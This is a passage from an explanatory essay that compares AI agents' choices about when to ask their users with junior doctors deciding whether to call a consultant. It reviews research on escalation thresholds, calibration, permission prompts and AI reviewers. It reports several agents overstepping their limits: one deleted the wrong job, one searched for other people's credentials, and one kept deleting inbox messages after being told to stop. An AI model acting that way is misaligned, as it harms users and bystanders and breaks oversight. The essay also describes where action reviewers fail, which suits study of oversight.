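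None of these values is wrong in itself, because the models weren't told how bad an error would be compared with a question. If an error is four times as bad as a question, the correct threshold is 75%, and only the first two models act too readily. If it is 20 times as bad, as in the invented ward example, the correct threshold is 95%, and six of the eight models act too readily. A company that doesn't measure a model's threshold before choosing the model accepts that threshold without knowing what it is.

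The single figure for each model is rough because some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly as the hinted accuracy increased. The tasks were simple choices between two answers, whereas an agent in real use makes a long series of decisions and can often look for more information before asking for help.

### How accurate the models took themselves to be

To estimate each model's confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint. If a model then escalated as often as it had with a 90% hint, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). On average they were right 75% to 80% of the time, but their self-estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model.

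This method infers a belief from behaviour. If leaving out the hint made a model escalate less for an unrelated reason, such as the shorter prompt, the model would still count as overconfident. But the method can distinguish poor calibration from a poor threshold, which a count of escalations can't do.

Overconfidence and a low threshold for acting did not always occur together. GPT-5-mini was underconfident in most conditions but had the lowest threshold, so it often acted despite its doubts. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident on average, with a self-estimate of 97%, but it was so inclined to escalate that its overconfidence made little difference when it had a hint. Qwen3.5-9B overestimated itself in nearly every condition, by up to 41 points, and also acted readily.

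Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate (80%) was close to its average accuracy (78%), but its self-estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. A user with tasks like those Wikipedia ones would get an overconfident agent.

### Stating the costs and teaching the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. They also tried letting the models reason more before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the choice that the 75% threshold required.

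| | Neither change | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |

Combining the costs with reasoning worked best for both models. Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B overall, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. It seems to have needed the costs to prompt it to escalate and the reasoning to work out when.

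The researchers got better results by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the chance of an error by the penalty for making one, and compare the result with the penalty for asking. The trained model made almost every decision correctly across error penalties from 2 to 50 times the penalty for asking. It did equally well on the film task, which the researchers had left out of the training.

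Without the hint, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the calculation correctly. The 84% also overstates the model's ability. A model that always puts its accuracy at around 80% will escalate every time if an error is at least eight times as bad as a question, because the threshold for acting is then 87.5% or higher. If an error is only twice as bad, it will act every time. These happen to be the right choices in most cases. When an error was four times as bad and the estimate mattered, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, not much better than chance.

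The training therefore corrected the model's threshold for escalating but did not teach it how often it was right. Agents in ordinary use rarely get a reliable hint about their accuracy, so estimating it is probably the harder half of the problem.

### Training that penalises questions

People use agents to save themselves work, so developers have a reason to discourage agents from asking questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training penalises an agent for burdening its user. They took precise requests for programming and web research, made them vague, and had another language model play a user who knew the precise version. The agent could question the simulated user while it worked.

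The agent earned up to 1 point for completing the task, and lost points according to how hard its questions were to answer:

| Type of question | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| The user can answer from the original precise request | None, with a bonus of 0.05 if every question is like this |
| The user thinks about it and has to say "I don't know" | −0.1 each |
| The user has to do extra work, such as reading the code | −0.5 each |

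Despite the penalty, the agent asked more questions in the programming task. The average rose from 0.5 to 1.2 per session, and most of the added questions were easy ones. The share of sessions with at least one question rose from 50% to 100% for vague requests, while the agent still seldom asked about precise ones. A version trained without the penalty asked more and more questions of the two burdensome kinds and did slightly worse at the task, scoring 53.4 against 56.3.

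This is probably because the penalty depended on the type of question. Easy questions carried no penalty, and they often helped the agent get the much larger reward for finishing the task. Penalising every question equally would give the agent a reason to drop the easy ones too. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) reports that penalising the number of interactions can reduce the user's effort but may also make the agent worse at its task.

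The threshold formula suggests how training could cause under-escalation. Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for success and deducts 0.3 for each question. An agent that learns to maximize this score will ask only when it is less than 70% sure. If a mistake actually hurts the user 20 times as much as a question does, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would then under-escalate when its confidence was between 70% and 95%, because training had penalized questions too heavily.

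Agents that have little reason to avoid asking can also cause problems. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies clarifying questions in software engineering, found that excess questions can take up the user's effort without improving the result. The answers can also fill the agent's working context with irrelevant material.

Sun and colleagues also tested the trained agent with 33 people who had programming experience. The participants worked through 100 software problems with each of three agents. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, against 35% for the others, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. But it also asked more questions that burdened users than the other agents did, and some participants complained of excessive or generic ones. It solved 71% of the problems, against 70% for the model it was trained from, so the extra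 questions did not noticeably increase the number of problems solved.

Another part of the reward taught the agent to respect users' preferences about how it interacted with them. The researchers defined 20 preferences, trained the agent on 12 and kept the other eight for testing. One of the 20 was to be asked no questions, which is the closest the study comes to testing an agent that must never bother anyone. But the main results average over all 20 preferences, so they don't show how often the agent asked such a user nothing and then got the task wrong.

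### How often a deployed agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and humans interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software company Cosmic.

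Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons why it had stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of these stops involved little judgement, such as when an agent lacked a password and couldn't continue without asking for it. In about a quarter of the stops, the agent was seeking approval or clarifying a vague request, which is closer to why a junior doctor rings a consultant.

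Anthropic sees Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, and says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. It also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often Claude asks.

Another difficulty is that complex tasks contain more to ask about. If a complex task involves five times as many doubtful decisions as a simple one, an agent that asks twice as often is asking about a smaller share of them. The Harvard surgeons avoided this problem by deciding in advance which events deserved a call. Researchers can likewise decide in advance what an agent should ask about by removing that information from its instructions.

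### Incomplete instructions

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested AI agents on 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote each instruction in 32 versions, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. In the vaguest versions, the user might ask the agent to remove "the old one" when several objects fitted that description. The agents worked in sealed test systems, and nobody approved each step.

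The researchers tested three models in different harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and run its tools. An agent "overstepped" if it changed the wrong object or did more than the job required.

| Harness and model | Asked | Did the job safely | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
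| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

These are shares of all runs. The abstract gives the share of runs that crossed a boundary as 55.8% to 67.8%, counting only runs in which the agent acted.

DeepSeek V4 almost never asked, and it had the most successes and the most oversteps. Compared with Haiku in Claude Code, it did the job safely in 15 more runs out of 100 and overstepped in 19 more. That trade is worthwhile only if an overstep does less harm than a success does good, which seems unlikely when the job is deleting things.

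The agents asked questions more often when the instruction didn't identify the target, but even with the vaguest instructions they still acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the agent. Most of those actions were mistakes. When agents acted on the vaguest instructions, they did the job safely 8.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% when the target was fully identified.

Agents acted about as often when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it would spread to a shared or live system. Haiku in Claude Code, which asked most often, asked in 42.0% of the low-damage cases and 47.1% of the high-damage ones. Under the threshold rule, agents should have asked far more often in the high-damage cases.

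Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask about, while danger doesn't. This is plausible, but a user could also answer "this will affect the live system, shall I go ahead?" GPT-5-mini made better decisions when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju put a number on how bad an error would be, so some models can use that information when they are given it. They may fail to work it out from the situation. However, Ji and colleagues tested only two levels of damage and signalled them only through the wording of the instruction, so a more vivid warning might have had more effect.

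*AM-Bench*, a test that Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) published in October, covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, 20,160 runs in all. They left out or blurred the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the restrictions on what the agent was allowed to do. These are the results when the information was missing altogether:

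| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Across all the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Nobody answered their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering them by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with full instructions. Success would have risen by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the restrictions were missing.

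These gains give a rough idea of how often agents asked in each situation. Full information led to success 76.5% of the time, and no run succeeded without the restrictions, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in about 4% of those runs. The same calculation implies that they asked in about a third of runs when the goal was missing, if those runs would have failed without asking. Both figures assume that agents asked about tasks of average difficulty. Agents seem to ask mainly when they can't continue, as when the goal is missing. When a restriction is missing, an agent can finish the job without noticing that it has done something forbidden.

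The versions with blurred restrictions are a fairer test than those that never mentioned the restriction, because the agent could see that some limit existed. Agents kept to the restrictions in only 46.6% of those runs, and answers to the questions they did ask would have raised success by 3.1 points. These agents had a reason to ask and mostly didn't, although the results can't show whether they missed the ambiguity or noticed it and guessed.

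In both studies, how often an agent asked depended a good deal on its harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that some harnesses make asking easier by providing a specific tool for it. If so, the rate of asking depends on the whole product, and a company could change it without retraining the model.

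### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

A chatbot can also fail to send a patient to a doctor urgently enough, which looks like under-escalation but needn't involve reluctance to interrupt. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. For every case, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

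In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered only four cases of two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, it made no such error in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of its error rate for emergencies in general.

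ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest that it misjudged how much care patients needed. In one asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. There was no senior clinician it might have been reluctant to disturb, and it recommended more care than necessary in 65% of the cases that patients could safely have managed at home. The test could not show whether it would ask clarifying questions, because the instructions told it not to.

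*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on one version of each of the four emergency cases. With the original format, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the models underrated it in 50% of responses if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to choose one letter. Part of the measured failure therefore depends on the test format. Many of the free answers told the patient to check something first and seek emergency care if it was abnormal, which is hard to score on a four-level scale.

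Newer models still sometimes underrate how urgent a case is. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not help much in deciding when to involve a human. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence "high" in all 23 emergency errors for which they gave a rating. They also gave that rating in 95.6% of all 1,665 rated responses, so it carried almost no information. A rule that sent patients to a human whenever the chatbot reported low confidence would have caught none of the 23 errors.

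## Is an agent that avoids bothering its user like a junior doctor who does not call?

An AI agent and a junior doctor both have to decide whether to ask for help, but they may get it wrong for different reasons. An agent can make the wrong choice without being embarrassed to ask. Its developer can also measure and change its behaviour more directly than a hospital can change a doctor's, so some hospital remedies are easier to apply to agents. Remedies that rely on somebody reading each request carefully may work less well, because an agent can send its user more requests in an afternoon than a consultant gets in a month of nights on call.

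### What the two have in common

The threshold formula applies to both AI agents and junior doctors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent makes an escalation decision every time it acts, since it could have asked first.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that went ahead when they should have asked, in examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user told an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Another agent hit a login error and, instead of asking for access, searched the system for credentials belonging to other people or other tasks. The first agent acted much like a junior doctor who settles on the most familiar diagnosis and starts treating it.

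An agent and a junior doctor may also both work for someone who dislikes interruptions. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. A developer who wants to please that user has a reason to make the agent ask less often, much as an irritable consultant makes a junior less likely to call.

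The harm can fall on someone who was not consulted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent queued deletions that would have destroyed other training work running on hundreds of processors. Harm can also appear later, for example when a company needs a backup that an agent deleted weeks earlier.

For many everyday tasks, the user is both the person the agent interrupts and the person a mistake would hurt, so they can reasonably choose fewer questions and more mistakes. A consultant who would rather not be woken has no right to make that choice, because the mistakes would hurt the patient.

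### Where the comparison breaks down

Hospitals need to know why a junior doctor didn't call before they can choose a remedy. An agent may ask few questions because it was told not to interrupt, its training penalised questions, its harness makes asking awkward, or it is poorly calibrated. These causes can explain the behaviour without any assumption that the agent feels fear or pride.

Developers can also separate the causes by experiment. They can remove an instruction and rerun the same task a hundred times, which a hospital cannot do with a junior doctor's night shift. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe how the software company Cursor did this with a model that approves or blocks agents' actions. If the model allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, Cursor usually concluded that the model's instructions were unclear and tightened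 them.

Changing a threshold is easier too, as the training of Qwen3.5-9B showed, although a developer has to measure each new model again.

The biggest practical difference is probably scale. One consultant's temper affects the juniors on duty that night, while a company can change an agent's behaviour for everyone who uses it, and a bad change spreads as quickly as a good one. Copies of the agent also make similar mistakes, so a thousand users may have the same problem before anyone notices the pattern.

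### How often users say yes

Many agents don't have to decide when to ask. Their harness stops them before certain actions and shows the user a permission prompt, however confident the agent is. These actions form a trigger list, which can be very long. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's standard setting used to require approval for every file change and every command to the computer.

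Users nearly always approve Claude's requests. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, then 97% in August 2026. Users were much more critical when Claude presented a plan for a whole piece of work, and rejected 39% of plans. Harvard attendings changed a patient's management at a similar rate when residents called about critical events.

| Who responded | What they considered | Share they rejected or changed |
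|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | A plan | 39% |
| Harvard attendings | A call about a critical event | 33% |
| Claude Code users | A single action | 3% |

A user therefore answers about 33 prompts for every action they reject, but reads only two or three plans for every one they reject. Some of those rejections presumably reflect taste rather than danger. Even so, reading a plan seems to be a much better use of the user's attention than answering a prompt about a single command, which, like an alarm on a hospital monitor, rarely calls for intervention.

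A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, a careful user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a study of coding. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

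The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also sells the product and was arguing for a change that reduces prompts. But even if ordinary users refused such commands twice as often, they would still approve nearly three-quarters of them.

Asking is much less useful when the user is inattentive. Suppose an error is 20 times as bad as a prompt, and the user never rejects a good action. If the user catches every bad action, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If the user catches only 13.6% of them, the threshold falls to 63%. At a catch rate of 5%, a prompt does as much harm as it prevents on average, even when the action is certain to be wrong. More prompts could make this worse by tiring the user further.

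Salerno and colleagues provide some independent evidence of this fatigue. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered their questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Carelessness is probably more common than this, since few people like to admit that they click without reading.

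Other users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions' experience. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed.

Watching an agent may not be enough when it works quickly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files, so even a careful user might have approved it.

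### What developers changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all responded by having a second AI model review actions in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's programming agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and blocked seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four of the blocked cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

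That is 240 times fewer interruptions, but the reviewer may approve something the user would have refused. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases of agents going too far, the reviewer blocked 90.3%. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. Cursor has made the system the default for new users.

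Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March 2026, and announced that it would become the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. Its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. That comparison included only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

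The engineers who built auto mode say that someone who carefully approves every action might be worse off with it. It seems a clear improvement for users who would otherwise turn the checks off. But it does little to make the agent ask better questions. A reviewer might stop an agent from deleting the wrong job, but it has less reason to stop one that spends three hours harmlessly building the wrong thing.

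### When to hand over during a task

An agent partway through a long task can also keep working and decide later whether to ask, as a junior doctor can check a patient again in half an hour. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, a mathematical problem about how long to wait before acting. Shaikh is an independent researcher, and the work is mainly theory.

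In the model, a small AI system produces an answer in a fixed number of steps and can hand the task to a stronger system at any point. After each step, it updates *b*, its estimated probability that its finished answer will be right, based partly on how uncertain it is about the next word. Because an AI system can be confident and wrong, Shaikh uses past tasks with known results to learn how such evidence relates to success.

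Suppose the small system's only alternative to handing over now is to finish alone. If the stronger system is right with probability *q*, handing over is better when:

*b* < *q* − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error) + (cost of the remaining work ÷ cost of an error)

Without the last term, this is the threshold for a junior whose consultant is sometimes wrong. The last term raises the threshold early in a task, because an early handover saves more work. In Shaikh's simulation, the threshold starts at 83% and falls to 75% at the final step.

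Under this rule, the system hands over too readily because the rule leaves out what the next few steps might reveal. Shaikh works backwards from the final step, comparing at each step the loss from handing over with the expected loss from taking one more step and making the best choice after that. In the simulation, the best threshold stays between 2% and 8% for most of the task, then jumps to 75% at the end. The system hands over 40% of tasks instead of 68%, and the share of correct answers rises from 93.4% to 96.0%.

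Waiting to ask works so well partly because a wrong answer does no damage until the task is finished. But a patient can get worse while the junior doctor waits, and an agent can delete a file on its third step. Early on, both should probably be much more confident before they proceed without asking.

Shaikh's central result is that calibration limits the excess loss from bad decisions. If the system uses the threshold in the formula, its average excess loss is at most the loss from an error times the average gap between its estimate and the best estimate the evidence allows. A bad estimate leads to a worse decision only when it falls on the opposite side of the threshold from the true probability. The excess loss then grows with the distance between the true probability and the threshold, which can't exceed the error in the estimate.

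The overconfident junior, for example, estimated a 97% chance of being right when the true chance was 85%, and an error carried a loss of 20, so the excess loss could be at most 0.12 × 20 = 2.4. The actual excess was 2, because staying silent had an expected loss of 3 and calling would have had a loss of 1.

Shaikh compares each system with an ideal one that uses the same threshold, so the result doesn't count losses from using the wrong threshold. For example, the embarrassed junior's estimate was exactly right, but the loss from staying silent was still 3 higher than the loss from calling. The result therefore doesn't establish Shaikh's broader claim that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. In the simulation, changing the rule improved the results even though the estimates stayed the same.

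Shaikh is more convincing about the danger of confident errors. When 30% of the tasks that the small system would fail looked like successes, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%. Anyone who judged the system by how rarely it handed over tasks would have thought it was improving.

A small test with real models supports part of the theory. Shaikh gave 257 programming tasks to a small model that could hand over to a larger one. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%, with a handover whenever the estimate fell below 50%, and used about as much computing as the small model alone. Shaikh used one fixed threshold, so didn't test the optimal-stopping schedule or the limit on excess cost. The larger model is also a poor stand-in for a busy user, because it can't get annoyed or stop reading.

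### Hospital remedies for agents

Each of the main hospital remedies has an equivalent for agents, and each could fail in its own way.

| Hospital remedy | Equivalent for an agent | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger list | Required approval for named kinds of action | The user approves without thinking, or the harmful action isn't on the list |
| Welcoming senior | Training that doesn't punish justified questions | The agent can't tell which questions are justified |
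| Early warning score | A check that doesn't rely on the agent's confidence | The check has the agent's blind spots, or considers each step separately |
| Second route for calls | A reviewer other than the busy user | The reviewer doesn't know what the user wanted, or nobody is available |
| Audit of calls not made | A review of actions the agent took without asking | The auditors look only at sessions that already seemed suspicious |

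A trigger list should work better for agents in one respect, because software can stop an agent until somebody approves, while junior doctors can forget or ignore a pocket card. But the software has to enforce the rule, since an agent that is only told to ask may not do so. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

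Yan also shows how an enforced list can fail. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

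People who set rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that considered every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unwanted action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered. It isn't clear why setting rules made people more permissive, and Yan recruited some of that group later without random assignment. But the result suggests keeping "ask" for cases where the user's answer is likely to be informative, and using "never" for actions the user can rule out in advance.

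Training that does not penalize justified questions is the equivalent of a welcoming senior. Sun and colleagues trained an agent this way for questions that users could easily answer. Such training would help an agent whose confidence threshold for acting alone is too low, but it would do much less for an overconfident one. A developer could also undo the benefit by later training the agent on users' responses. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent trained on a tired user's approvals could learn never to ask.

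Auto mode's classifier resembles an early warning score because Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations. An explanation of why a dangerous action is safe therefore can't affect the classifier's decision. Including the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at detecting actions that went too far.

It recognised most of the dangerous actions it let through as dangerous, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to them. For instance, it took a request to tidy up some code as permission to erase part of the code's history. More sensitive detection wouldn't fix this. A check can also miss gradual damage, such as when an agent makes twenty small changes that are each harmless but together break a system. OpenAI's reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of the actions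 in OpenAI's example.

The agent could also send the request to someone other than the user. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish a task may treat a request for approval as one more obstacle. But an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent, particularly if both run on similar models, and may have less information than the user about what the user wanted. Auto mode goes back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the session if nobody is there to ask.

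An agent could also escalate to another person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who had built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a workplace chat for someone to review. He later dropped it for auto mode, but he still checks each action himself when the work affects other teams. For that kind of work, asking the team that would be harmed might be even better, much as Martha's Rule involves patients and families. This would fail if that team also received hundreds of requests a day and began approving them unread.

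Agents should be much easier to audit than doctors, because software can record every action and the information the agent had at the time. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The lower rate with auto mode is encouraging, but people who choose it may do different work, and another AI model judged the harm.

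More importantly, auditors can't tell from flagged sessions how often an agent guessed and nobody noticed. To find out, they would have to sample ordinary sessions at random and, before seeing how the work turned out, decide what the agent should have asked about. The Harvard surgeons had to rely on residents' memories, but a company that keeps complete logs could run the same audit every week.
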